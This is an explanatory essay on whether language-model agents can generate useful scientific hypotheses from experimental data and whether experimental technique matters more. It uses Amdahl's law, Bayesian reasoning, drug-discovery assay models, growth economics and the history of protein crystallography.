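# Can language models turn experimental data into useful hypotheses, and is experimental technique the real bottleneck in the natural sciences?

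## The claim, and the steps of research it compares

A hypothesis is a proposed explanation or prediction that an experiment or observation could count for or against. Scientists have always formed hypotheses by reading, talking and thinking about earlier results. In the last few years, they have also begun to get hypotheses from large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks, trained mainly on text, that can write, reason in steps and produce code. Companies and university groups now use these models to build agents, which plan towards a goal and use tools such as databases, code and laboratory instruments. A few agents are designed mainly to propose hypotheses for people to test.

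Some scientists doubt that hypotheses from language models will speed up their work much. The strongest version of their view is that proposing hypotheses is the least valuable part of natural science, and finding new ways to observe nature is the most valuable. The molecular biologist Sydney Brenner came close to this when he said that progress depends on "new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Sydney Brenner*). A technique here is a repeatable way of producing, measuring or changing something in nature, including the instrument and the skill to use it. The physicist Freeman Dyson was milder. According to Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, he argued that tools drive scientific revolutions as much as ideas do, or more. Neither man quite called hypotheses the least valuable part of science.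 Brenner also said that getting the sequence would be the easy part of the Human Genome Project, and that finding out what it meant would be hard because those problems were intellectual.

### The research cycle, in a flask of yeast

A researcher might notice that one of her laboratory's strains of baker's yeast clouded a flask of rich broth overnight but left a flask of minimal medium almost clear. The minimal medium has sugar, salts and vitamins but no amino acids. From this observation, she proposes that the strain has lost a working gene for making histidine, an amino acid that the rich broth supplies.

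She designs a test whose result would differ if she were wrong. If the strain cannot make histidine, adding some to the minimal medium should restore growth, and adding leucine, a different amino acid, should not. She sets up flasks with histidine, with leucine and with neither, and grows a healthy strain alongside for comparison. The next day she measures how cloudy each flask is by shining light through the liquid. Then she interprets the readings. Growth only with histidine is far more probable if her hypothesis is right than if she had put too few cells in the original flask. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, determines how far the result should shift her belief.

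The hypothesis took her perhaps a minute, while the flasks took a night. The steps in between also involve more work than a summary suggests. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, quotes an instruction from a real yeast protocol to inoculate a few millilitres of medium and incubate it "with shaking overnight at 30 °C". Overnight could mean 12 hours or 24, and shaking could mean 20 revolutions per minute or 400, so the cells may end up in different physiological states. An experienced technician knows which reading to choose. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls this kind of craft tacit knowledge. It concedes that base models lack this knowledge, though scientists can write some of it down as instruction files for agents.

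### Three claims that people run together

The sceptical view usually arrives as one complaint, but it contains three claims, and someone could accept any of them while rejecting the others.

One claim is that ideas are plentiful. The yeast researcher could list a dozen explanations for a clear flask, such as a different missing nutrient, a dead starter culture, a faulty incubator, or detergent left in the glass. This claim is about the number of ideas. It doesn't cover the hit rate, which is the share of tested hypotheses that the test supports, so a laboratory can have far too many hypotheses and still need a better one.

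Another is that testing is slow. The constraint is throughput, the number of tests a laboratory can run in a given time with existing techniques. A robot that filled a plate of small wells could try all twenty standard amino acids in the night that the researcher spent on two. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that a computer can check a candidate answer in mathematics or program search at negligible cost, often at once, whereas each biomedical test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that as the cost of generating another hypothesis approaches zero, the cost of physically testing it will hardly change without major investment in infrastructure, so automated ideation merely moves the backlog to the laboratory.

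The remaining claim is that some questions cannot be tested until someone invents a new mode of observation, meaning a technique that makes a whole class of things measurable for the first time. Suppose the yeast researcher wants to know which letter of the strain's DNA has changed. Before DNA sequencing, she could have crossed strains to work out roughly where on a chromosome the fault lay, but she could not have identified the letter, however many flasks of yeast she or a robot prepared.

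King also distinguishes between kinds of experimental work. In conventional design, researchers take the intervention and the measurement as known and decide how to allocate, control and repeat them. Selection means picking the next experiment from a predefined list or range of settings, and King judges that every existing AI scientist works within a set of actions that people specified in advance. Inventing a measurement is a different task. King says great advances have often depended on such inventions, including the telescope, the cloud chamber and the DNA sequencer.

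The distinction matters for what a funder should buy. More robots and bench space will help if testing is slow, but if the needed measurement does not exist, even a hundred times the throughput on the wrong assay (a standardised laboratory test) will help very little. Long laboratory queues therefore support the claim about throughput, but people often cite them as though they also showed that new instruments matter most.

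The word "valuable" is also ambiguous. A bottleneck is the step whose improvement would speed up the whole process most, so the claim that hypotheses are not the bottleneck now is about the value of one more. A laboratory with forty untested ideas gains little from another. The claim that hypotheses are the least valuable part of science is about everything they contribute, and a researcher with none would not know which amino acid to add to the flask. Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* makes the first kind of claim. It argues that as the cost of hypotheses approaches zero, the capacity to test them becomes the limiting factor, and public money should move from funding ideas towards funding instruments. That could be entirely right even if good hypotheses were responsible for most of the scientific progress so far.

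Biologists already argued about the value of hypotheses as genomics grew. *Methodological Function of Hypotheses in Science* (2000) describes a 1999 editorial in which a Dr. Goodman argued that large-scale sequencing needs no hypothesis. The cancer biologist Robert Weinberg later complained that genomic studies of cancer had produced little for the time and money spent on them. His article defending hypothesis-driven experiments was paired with one by Todd Golub titled "Data First". *Here is the evidence, now what is the hypothesis?* (Kell and Oliver, 2004) had already argued that programmes led by data and technology complement hypothesis-led work rather than replace it. If so, it may not be possible to rank the two clearly by overall value, because each makes the other more valuable.

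### How a language model receives experimental data

Whether LLMs can propose anything useful from an experiment depends partly on the form in which they receive information about it. *Who's Working On It?*, an essay on AI-controlled experiments, lists the usual inputs: genomic sequences, images, chemical measurements, molecular structures and published papers.

The simplest way to give a language model data is to paste in a table as text. Software splits the text, including the numbers, into short pieces called tokens, which the model processes in order. A plate reader that measures 96 small yeast cultures every 15 minutes for a day produces 9,216 readings. A current model can accept that much text, but a few lines of code can find a trend in so many numbers more reliably. Many models also accept images. Software divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers,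 which the model processes together with any text. A researcher can therefore supply a photograph of colonies on a dish or a plotted growth curve. The plot makes the shape of the growth easy to see but loses the exact values.

For larger datasets, the researcher gives an agent the file itself. The agent writes and runs a short program that lists the file's columns, and gets the printed output back as text. It then writes another to compute averages or fit a curve, and changes its plan based on the results. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, built a benchmark for such agents from datasets that together hold 17.98 million records, far too many to paste into a prompt. The method's weakness is that the model receives only what its programs print. If the wells at the edge of the plate dried out overnight and no program compares the edge with the middle,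 the analysis will miss it.

The origin of a hypothesis matters as well as the format of the data. A literature-derived hypothesis combines findings from published papers. King recounts the classic case, from 1986, in which Don Swanson connected separate bodies of writing on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder of the fingers and toes, although no publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome. A data-derived hypothesis is inferred from measurements, including ones that nobody has yet published or explained. In the yeast laboratory, it might start from a pattern in the plate-reader file, where the strain stops growing at a density that rises with the amount of histidine supplied. That pattern suggests the cells are running out of something they cannot make.

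The last inference is the hard part. Xie and colleagues stress that finding a pattern does not explain how it arises. In their catalyst example, the pattern is that the reaction slows over time, and the hypothesis is that molecules gradually block the sites on the catalyst where the reaction happens. Measurements cover only some of the possible conditions, so several mechanisms may fit them, and a good hypothesis has to imply what would happen under untested conditions. In Xie and colleagues' sample of papers from high-impact journals, 70.2% offered a mechanism as an explanation, so software that found only correlations would not provide the kind of explanation that most such papers offer.

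Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, argue that systems which draw only on published literature can do little beyond recombining it. They add that much of what laboratories know about dead ends is in failed experiments and abandoned notebooks, and that little of this enters training data. Swanson's example shows that recombination can still yield something new. Working from experimental data removes part of the limit, but a dataset contains only what existing instruments could record, so what a model can learn from it depends on experimental technique. For example, growth curves do not contain the DNA letter that changed, however well a model analyses them.

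### Who holds which view

Google's Co-Scientist team comes closest to saying that hypotheses are scarce. In Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the announcement of 19 May, the team wrote that in an era of information overload the search for the right idea "has become a significant bottleneck for progress", and pointed to collaborations with laboratories as support. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, similarly said in IISc's *Fireside Chat* that scientific taste, which he thinks a researcher needs to ask the right question and formulate a hypothesis, is "probably the hardest thing in science". Co-Scientist is a group of agents, all running on Google's Gemini model, that generate hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament of paired comparisons and refine the top-ranked ones. It works from scientific literature, web search and databases such as ChEMBL, which covers drug-like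 molecules, and UniProt, which covers proteins. A rival system from the nonprofit FutureHouse also evaluates data from certain classes of biological experiment, according to Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026).

Two months after the announcement, Google DeepMind published *Conjecture Machines*, which states that "Most scientists have no shortage of ideas." *Conjecture Machines* uses Karl Popper's picture of science as conjecture and refutation. It argues that agents have made conjectures easy to produce, while refuting them in most fields still depends on physical work and institutions, so the gap between what agents propose and what laboratories can check is widening. The constraint is therefore validation, the testing of a hypothesis against new measurements that could have contradicted it. Mathematics is partly exempt because a computer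 can verify a proof written in a formal language. Google DeepMind wants governments to open existing experimental facilities to outside researchers and to fund automated laboratories, but admits that automated laboratories suit only some fields and that cell lines still need time to grow.

The two statements are mostly compatible, though they look contradictory. The essay says the challenge is knowing which ideas to pursue, and in May the team wrote about needles in haystacks. Both describe a surplus of candidates and a shortage of good ones. They propose different remedies, each suited to its occasion, since a hypothesis tool was about to be released in May and the July essay was addressed to policymakers and funders. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, argues instead that ideas were scarce and slow to produce for centuries and that AI has only now made them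 abundant. His account makes verification the constraint today without implying that ideas were ever worth little.

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, written a few weeks after the May announcement, argues that the real bottlenecks in biomedical science are physical, institutional and human. A grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and may be rejected. Breeding a mouse colony to the right genotype takes many months, and some disease models give no meaningful reading until the animals have aged. Ethics boards, contracts between universities, visas and peer review add further delays. Blekhman cites Capable, a start-up that announced it could go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six modules in its platform was AI drug design, and he credits the speed to an in-house animal facility, pre-approved protocols and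 veterinarians on standby. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* makes a similar case, with an estimate that scientists in the United States spend roughly 45% of their time on administration.

Blekhman supports the point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the share of time that part takes. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, making them a hundred times faster shortens the whole by just under 5%, or about five weeks of a two-year project. The 5% is an illustration rather than a measurement, and the calculation assumes that the other 95% doesn't change. A better hypothesis that avoided one failed six-month round of mouse work would save about five times as much. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the speed of research,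 AI can compare earlier results with many competing hypotheses to improve the design of the next experiment.

Neither Blekhman nor Google DeepMind says that new modes of observation are the most valuable. Faster ethics reviews and robots that run familiar assays are not new instruments. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, do support that part of the claim. According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, he credits platform tools such as CRISPR gene editing with more than half of progress in biology. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), a study of tens of millions of papers, concludes that major discoveries have been "most consistently linked with new views on nature" and calls for AI that expands what scientists can sense and try as well as what they can analyse. Bao and colleagues go further and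 want AI systems to include new measurements and instruments in what they propose.

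## Formal arguments: what limits discovery when ideas become cheap

### Amdahl's law and a 36-month project

Blekhman's estimate that faster hypotheses would save about five weeks of a two-year project rests on Amdahl's law. If a step takes a fraction f of a project's time and becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes S times faster, where

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a biology project lasts 36 months. The researchers spend 2 months drawing up hypotheses, 30 months testing ten of them one after another, and 4 months writing up, so f is 2/36. If a language model draws up the hypotheses ten times faster, S is 1.05. If it draws them up instantly, f/k is zero and S is 36/34, or 1.06, so the researchers finish two months early. Cutting each test from three months to two would save ten months and give an S of 1.38.

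Amdahl's law holds every other step fixed, but a laboratory that saves money on one step can spend it on the others. The economist Benjamin Jones allows for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He models research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, with one parameter for how severely the slowest tasks hold back the whole. Amdahl's law corresponds to one value of that parameter. Jones and a co-author had earlier estimated the parameter in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median close to that value, but they compared the contributions of people, not machines.

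Machines, materials and buildings take roughly a third of research spending. In Jones's model, making all of them infinitely productive would multiply the rate of progress by 2.25. Amdahl's law alone would give 1.5, and the rest comes from moving the freed money to tasks that people still do. If AI can do only half of that non-labour share, while microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings stay as they are, the multiplier falls to 1.44. For the 36-month project, moving money this way would raise the multiplier from free hypotheses from 1.06 to about 1.12, assuming that each step's cost is proportional to its duration.

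### Better hypotheses save tests

These calculations assume that the model produces hypotheses faster but no better, so the researchers still need ten tests. Better hypotheses would reduce that number. If each hypothesis has probability p of passing its test, independently of the others, the expected number of tests up to the first success is 1/p, which is ten at a hit rate of 1 in 10 and five at 1 in 5. Doubling the hit rate in this way would shorten the project from 36 months to 21 on average, making S 1.71. If the model took four months to produce its list, twice as long as the researchers, the project would still take only 23 months on average.

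The number of tests needed to find a success can vary widely from the average. With a hit rate of 1 in 10, there is a 35% chance that the first ten tests all fail, and with 1 in 5 the chance is 11%. These figures assume that the hypotheses fail independently, so they may be too low for a language model, whose hypotheses may share a mistaken premise and fail together. A laboratory that can run all ten tests at once would save little time by raising its hit rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, though it would halve its spending per success.

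Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, allow for this effect by writing research productivity as the product of four terms, for choosing a question, generating an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. Doubling any term doubles the product, even if another term is much smaller. Amdahl's law instead adds the durations of steps. Both can describe the same laboratory, because the times of successive steps add while the chances of getting each step right multiply.

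The value of a better hit rate also depends on how much a failed test wastes. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) points out that in software, AI can run through all four stages thousands of times without touching the physical world. A wrong idea then wastes only a few seconds of computing. A laboratory saves more by choosing the right experiment when experiments are slow. Good hypotheses are therefore more valuable in that case, although sceptics cite the slowness of experiments as their main evidence that hypotheses matter little.

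### Cheap hypotheses and false positives

The argument so far assumes that every test gives the right answer, but real tests are sometimes wrong. A test's sensitivity is the share of true hypotheses that it supports, and its false-positive rate is the share of false hypotheses that it supports. The prior is the probability, before the test, that a hypothesis is true. The table shows the results of testing 1,000 hypotheses with a sensitivity of 0.8.

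| Prior | False-positive rate | True hypotheses supported | False hypotheses supported | Share of positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 8 | 4.95 | 62% |

A laboratory can move from the first row to the second without changing its experimental methods, just by accepting a longer list of hypotheses in which a smaller share are true. A model that produces hypotheses with almost no effort makes that easy. The hit rate falls only from 12.5% to about 6%, but most of the hits are now wrong. To restore the original share of correct hits, the laboratory needs a test with about a tenth of the false positive rate. If better hypotheses raised the prior to 0.2 instead, 80% of the original test's positive results would be correct.

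Small studies further lower the share of positive results that are right, because they miss more true effects. A 2015 editorial on neuroscience, *Preclinical data reproducibility for R&D*, lists small, underpowered studies among the reasons that positive results are less likely to be true. If sensitivity in the first row dropped from 0.8 to 0.2, only 31% of positive results would be right.

Repeating the test filters out false positives only if the second test makes its errors independently of the first. If it does, retesting the 57 or so positives in the second row would raise the share that are right from 14% to 72%, and lose one or two of the eight true hypotheses. Asimov Press quotes Sam Rodriques, who leads FutureHouse, on a project in his laboratory that kept failing because a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket interfered with an enzyme reaction. More repeats with the same gasket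 would have reproduced the error. It took six months to find the cause.

### When no available instrument can tell two hypotheses apart

Bayes' rule says how far a result should shift belief:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

In the table's first row, the odds before the test are 100 to 900 and the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.8/0.05, or 16. The odds afterwards are 16 to 9, which gives the 64% in the last column. The stricter test in the third row has a likelihood ratio of 160.

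The ratio can also be exactly 1. Suppose one hypothesis about the yeast strain is that a changed DNA letter at position 300 has disabled a particular gene for making histidine, and another is that the change is at position 500 in the same gene. Either change would stop the cells making histidine, so both hypotheses predict the same growth curve in every medium. Any plate reader measurement is therefore equally probable under both, and even a thousand repeats would leave the odds unchanged. More intelligent analysis of the growth curves would not help either, because no pattern in them is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other.

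An instrument that separates two hypotheses weakly is much better than one that doesn't separate them at all, because high throughput can make up for a weak measurement. If each of fifty independent readings is only 1.1 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, together they multiply the odds by about 117. But a new mode of observation can separate hypotheses at once, as crystallography did for hypotheses about the positions of atoms. A DNA sequencer that misread one letter in a thousand would give a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 from a single reading of position 300.

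Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives the real example of particle physics, where physicists have developed many theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Republic of Science adds that astronomers and particle physicists already plan on this basis, with each community meeting periodically to agree which telescopes or accelerators would test its most promising hypotheses. Such an instrument is also a safer investment than a bet on one theory, because it can test many.

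The argument is valid, but its premise is hard to satisfy, because both hypotheses have to predict the same result in every experiment that existing techniques allow. Researchers may believe this only because nobody has thought of the right experiment. A geneticist without a sequencer might still separate positions 300 and 500 by crossing the strain with others that have known faults in the same gene, then counting the rare offspring that can make histidine again. Finding such an experiment takes intelligence but no new instrument. Reasoning can also change the odds before the test, for example by showing that one hypothesis conflicts with an old result that nobody had connected to it. So Bayes' rule shows that a technique can be decisive, but not how often scientists face two hypotheses that existing techniques can't separate.

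### Predictive validity against throughput

In drug discovery, the measurement is usually an assay or an animal model that stands in for a patient. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models how much the quality of that stand-in matters. In the model, each candidate drug has a true score, for how well it would do in people, and an assay score. Both scores follow bell curves, and their correlation is the assay's predictive validity. At a correlation of 1 the assay ranks candidates perfectly, and at 0 it ranks them at random.

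In Scannell and Bosley's model, researchers keep only the candidates whose assay score passes a threshold. Screening more candidates lets them set the threshold higher, so throughput and strictness are the same quantity in the model. A selected candidate succeeds if its true score passes a second threshold, which stands for approval. Scannell and Bosley calculated the share of selected candidates that would succeed if 1 in 100 candidates were good enough, and if 1 in 100,000 were. Over much of the range, raising the correlation between assay scores and true scores by 0.1 improved that share more than screening ten times as many candidates. They report that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a hundredfold change in throughput.

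A simpler calculation with the same bell curves shows that these figures are plausible. The average true score of the selected candidates is their average assay score multiplied by the correlation. The table gives this average in standard deviations above the mean of all candidates.

| Correlation | Keep the top 1 in 1,000 | Keep the top 1 in 10,000 | Keep the top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
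| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| 0.4 | 1.35 | 1.58 | 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| 0.6 | 2.02 | 2.38 | 2.69 |

At a correlation of 0.5, screening ten times as many candidates raises the average from 1.68 to 1.98. A better assay, with a correlation of 0.6, reaches 2.02 without extra screening. At a correlation of 0.3, screening a hundred times as many candidates raises the average no more than improving the correlation to 0.4 does. Scannell and Bosley suggest that most people in drug discovery would consider a tenfold increase in throughput large, but a 0.1 difference in correlation too small to distinguish from experimental noise.

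Once the assay is already very good, increasing throughput helps more than improving validity. At a correlation of 0.9, tenfold throughput adds 0.53 to the average true score, while raising the correlation by another 0.1 adds 0.34. Scannell and Bosley therefore advise investing in validity first and throughput later.

Several mediocre assays in a row are a poor substitute for one good one. Scannell and Bosley considered a case where a tenth of candidates are good and each assay's threshold admits a tenth of the starting set. With a single assay at a correlation of 0.9, researchers screen 14 candidates for every good one they find. With two assays at 0.7 they screen 33, and with three at 0.6 they screen 70. A second assay can make the selection worse if its results agree closely with the first assay's but poorly with results in patients.

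The model was meant to explain why drug research became less productive even as its tools improved. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved roughly every nine years. Yet the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Scannell and Bosley argue that researchers use up their best disease models. A disease model that predicts well soon leads to good treatments, and research then moves to diseases whose models predict badly. They suggest that the rate at which scientists create valid new models may now be the main constraint on the industry.

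That remains a hypothesis. Nobody can measure predictive validity precisely, because that would require giving large numbers of drug candidates to patients, including those the assay rejected. Their model also contains a rival explanation, in which a higher standard for approval makes the same assays perform worse. But if they are right, the saying that technique matters most needs refining. Faster sequencing and chemistry were also advances in technique, and they did not stop the decline. On this account, the industry lacked techniques whose results agreed better with what happens in patients. A more faithful mouse model could meet that need without being a new mode of observation.

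Their definition of predictive validity also covers judgement, such as the gut feelings of an experienced medicinal chemist, as well as laboratory assays, so it should cover a language model that ranks hypotheses. If the model's ranking agreed with later results slightly better than the chemist's, the improvement could help as much as a large increase in screening. If it barely agreed with those results, choosing from a million hypotheses would be little better than choosing from a thousand.

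### Amodei's reply

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that techniques do matter most, but someone has to think of them first, and AI could help with that. Amodei credits more than half of biology's progress to discoveries that come, he estimates, about once a year. Most of his examples are techniques, such as genome sequencing and optogenetics, which makes neurons fire in response to light, but he also lists conceptual insights such as the germ theory of disease. He believes that a shortage of talented, creative researchers holds back such discoveries, and that many more of these researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more.

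Part of his evidence is that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than random search. But they could also repeat their success because early discoveries bring money, equipment and good students. He also argues that many techniques could have come years earlier. His best example is CRISPR, which biologists had known about in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use for general gene editing. Some of that delay was probably because they needed other techniques first. Researchers couldn't recognise that the bacteria were storing fragments of viral DNA until they had sequenced enough viruses.

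Amodei adds that successful projects were often scrappy or afterthoughts, not massively funded. That suggests ingenuity mattered more than money, but a list of successes leaves out the scrappy projects that failed. He says a lack of support from other scientists delayed many of the discoveries by years. More talent would not obviously fix this problem, which sounds much like the institutional delays Blekhman describes.

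The past increase in researchers raises another doubt. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that economic models usually predict more growth from more researchers, and that the large number already added complicates this prediction. Amodei could answer that he means exceptional researchers rather than more of the usual kind. No hiring programme has tried anything like the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that he says powerful AI would amount to.

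Amdahl's law limits how fast one project can go, but Amodei's claim is about how many techniques appear each year, so the law doesn't directly refute him. If a technique takes five years to develop, ten groups working side by side can still produce two a year. Amodei thinks that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, are independent enough to be made in parallel. He concedes that some must wait for others, and that experiments and hardware need a certain number of rounds however much intelligence is available. He therefore predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, and is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one.

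Asimov Press replies that tools such as CRISPR ultimately come from a deeper understanding of how cells work, which researchers gain through slow experiments. Human cells divide about once a day, and cloning a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week. If Asimov Press is right, more discoveries depend on earlier ones than Amodei assumes. Ten groups also need ten sets of laboratory space and equipment, which a datacenter doesn't provide.

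### Weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built a model that allows a rough test of such hopes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a set of tasks that all have to be done. A parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the scarcest tasks limit total output, as the weakest link limits a chain. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

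(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's law with an infinite k. Setting s to 2/36 gives 1.06 again. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which makes weak links limit output more. If AI becomes infinitely productive at half of the work people do, worth a third of the economy, output rises by only about 19% (they give 18%). If σ were 1, the gain would be infinite, so the result depends heavily on a parameter that nobody knows exactly.

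That calculation holds the set of automated tasks fixed. In the full model, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including some involved in producing ideas. Growth therefore accelerates, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. In an earlier version, which Agrawal and colleagues cite, the gain was 19% after 40 years. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes would become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always required people.

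The historical record gives the cautious version some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises an article by Charles Jones, reports that US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, computers and better scientific instruments didn't change that rate, although growth might have slowed without them. The measurements behind the model are less solid. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate how many tasks industries had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". When they halve its estimates, the minimum rate at which machines outpace people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

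The model is about total output, so it can't refute a prediction about biology. Medicine could advance ten times faster while the economy grew at nearly its usual pace, since better health adds much more to people's lives than to national income. The logic of weak links does apply to the laboratory, and choosing a hypothesis is one of those links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and "what hypothesis to test". An AI that made those choices well would remove a weak link that faster computers left in place.

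Amodei's view differs from the model mainly on whether the other links would then remain bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas form a single stock that improves machines across all tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that people have strong incentives to aim innovation at the tasks that slow everything else down. CRISPR, for example, improved gene editing, which had been slow and difficult. If AI can find such techniques deliberately, weak links may not last as long as the model implies. Coey admits that "it takes a model to beat a model" and hasn't built one with this feature.

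Benjamin Jones's model of research gives a more direct test of Amodei's tenfold figure. With a fixed budget and bottlenecks as strong as those in Amdahl's law, research cannot speed up tenfold until AI takes over about half of the tasks that human researchers now do, however well it does them. If AI took over 80% of those tasks, making research machines ten times as productive would be enough. If it took over only 25%, the speedup could never exceed fourfold.

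A system that only proposes hypotheses, and so replaces 2 of 36 months of work, is far below that threshold. Amodei has in mind an AI that also designs experiments, directs robots and people, and invents methods of measurement. Such a system might pass the threshold if most of the work of creating a technique is design, but would fall short if most of it is building the instrument and finding out why it doesn't work, even when AI has designed it.

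## Historical cases: crystallography, sequencing and electron microscopy

People who think experimental technique is the bottleneck usually argue from history. X-ray crystallography, DNA sequencing and electron microscopy each let scientists measure things nobody had measured before, and new fields grew out of the results. Scientists often wrote down what they expected to find, so these histories also give some idea of how much their hypotheses contributed.

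### X-ray crystallography and the phase problem

Neighbouring atoms in a molecule are about 1.5 ångströms apart (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). Visible light has a wavelength of about 4,000 Å or more, so an ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish one atom from the next. X-rays have a short enough wavelength, but nobody can make a lens that focuses them sharply enough to form an image of atoms. Crystallographers fire an X-ray beam through a crystal, in which the same molecule repeats in a lattice, and work out the atoms' positions from the pattern of spots on a film or detector.

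A spot appears where X-rays reflected from successive layers of the crystal reinforce one another. If the layers are a distance d apart and the beam meets them at an angle θ, the ray from the deeper layer travels an extra distance of 2d sin θ. The rays reinforce when that distance is a whole number n of wavelengths λ, which is Bragg's law:

nλ = 2d sin θ

A copper source gives X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 Å. Layers 3.4 Å apart then produce their first spot at a θ of 13°, and layers 34 Å apart at 1.3°. Fine detail therefore appears towards the edge of the pattern, and larger repeats near the centre.

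X-ray crystallography began as the test of a hypothesis. In 1912 the physicist Max von Laue reasoned that if X-rays were waves and crystals were regular lattices, a crystal should scatter the rays into a pattern. Two colleagues tried the experiment and saw the pattern. Lawrence Bragg and his father William soon worked out the structures of simple crystals. In table salt they found no separate molecules of sodium chloride, only sodium and chlorine alternating in every direction, a finding the chemist Henry Armstrong still objected to in 1927.

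Proteins were much harder, because a photograph contains only half of the necessary information. Each spot corresponds to a wave of electron density running through the crystal, and adding up all the waves shows where the atoms are. Along one direction, and leaving out a scaling constant, the sum is

density at x = Σ |F| cos(2πhx − α)

where h is the number of times a wave repeats across one unit of the crystal, |F| is its amplitude and α is its phase, meaning how far along its peaks lie. The brightness of a spot gives the amplitude, but nothing on the film gives the phase. The same amplitudes with different phases add up to a different molecule. Crystallographers call this the phase problem.

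Max Perutz began working on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, in 1937. According to *Protein crystallography and drug discovery*, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal had told him that X-ray crystallography was the only way to solve the structure of proteins, and the work took him 22 years. *Wandering about allostery* reports that scientists universally considered the task impossible, and that the data Perutz and his colleague John Kendrew presented in 1949 would have discouraged most people. Around 1953 Perutz's group found a method that worked, attaching mercury to the protein without disturbing the crystal.

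A mercury atom has 80 electrons and a carbon atom has 6, so the mercury changes the brightness of many spots. Suppose that a spot's amplitude is 100 without mercury and 110 with it. From the changes across all the spots, the crystallographer works out where the mercury sits, which gives the amplitude of its own contribution, say 20, and its phase. The two contributions add like arrows:

110² = 100² + 20² + 2 × 100 × 20 × cos Δ

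Here Δ is the angle between the protein's phase and the mercury's. The equation gives cos Δ = 0.425, so the protein's phase is either 65° ahead of the mercury's or 65° behind it. A second heavy atom, bound at a different site, shows which of the two is correct. *Facing the phase problem* calls this method multiple isomorphous replacement.

Getting heavy atoms to bind in the right place was mostly trial and error. Kendrew, who was working on the related protein myoglobin, described the search in his 1962 Nobel lecture. His group first tried a rational approach, attaching heavy atoms to the haem group, the part of the protein that holds iron, but traces of oxygen kept displacing them. With no theory to guide them, they then crystallised myoglobin with one substance after another and looked for changes in the X-ray pattern. They examined several hundred before finding two or three that met all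 the criteria, a hit rate of around 1%.

By 1960 both groups had their structures. *Happy 100th, structural biology* says that Kendrew and Perutz expected orderly helices but found complex folds. In a passage quoted on a University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire course page, Kendrew remarked on the molecule's lack of symmetry and said it was more complicated than any theory had predicted. A longer list of hypotheses would have helped little, because no theorist had proposed the right answer.

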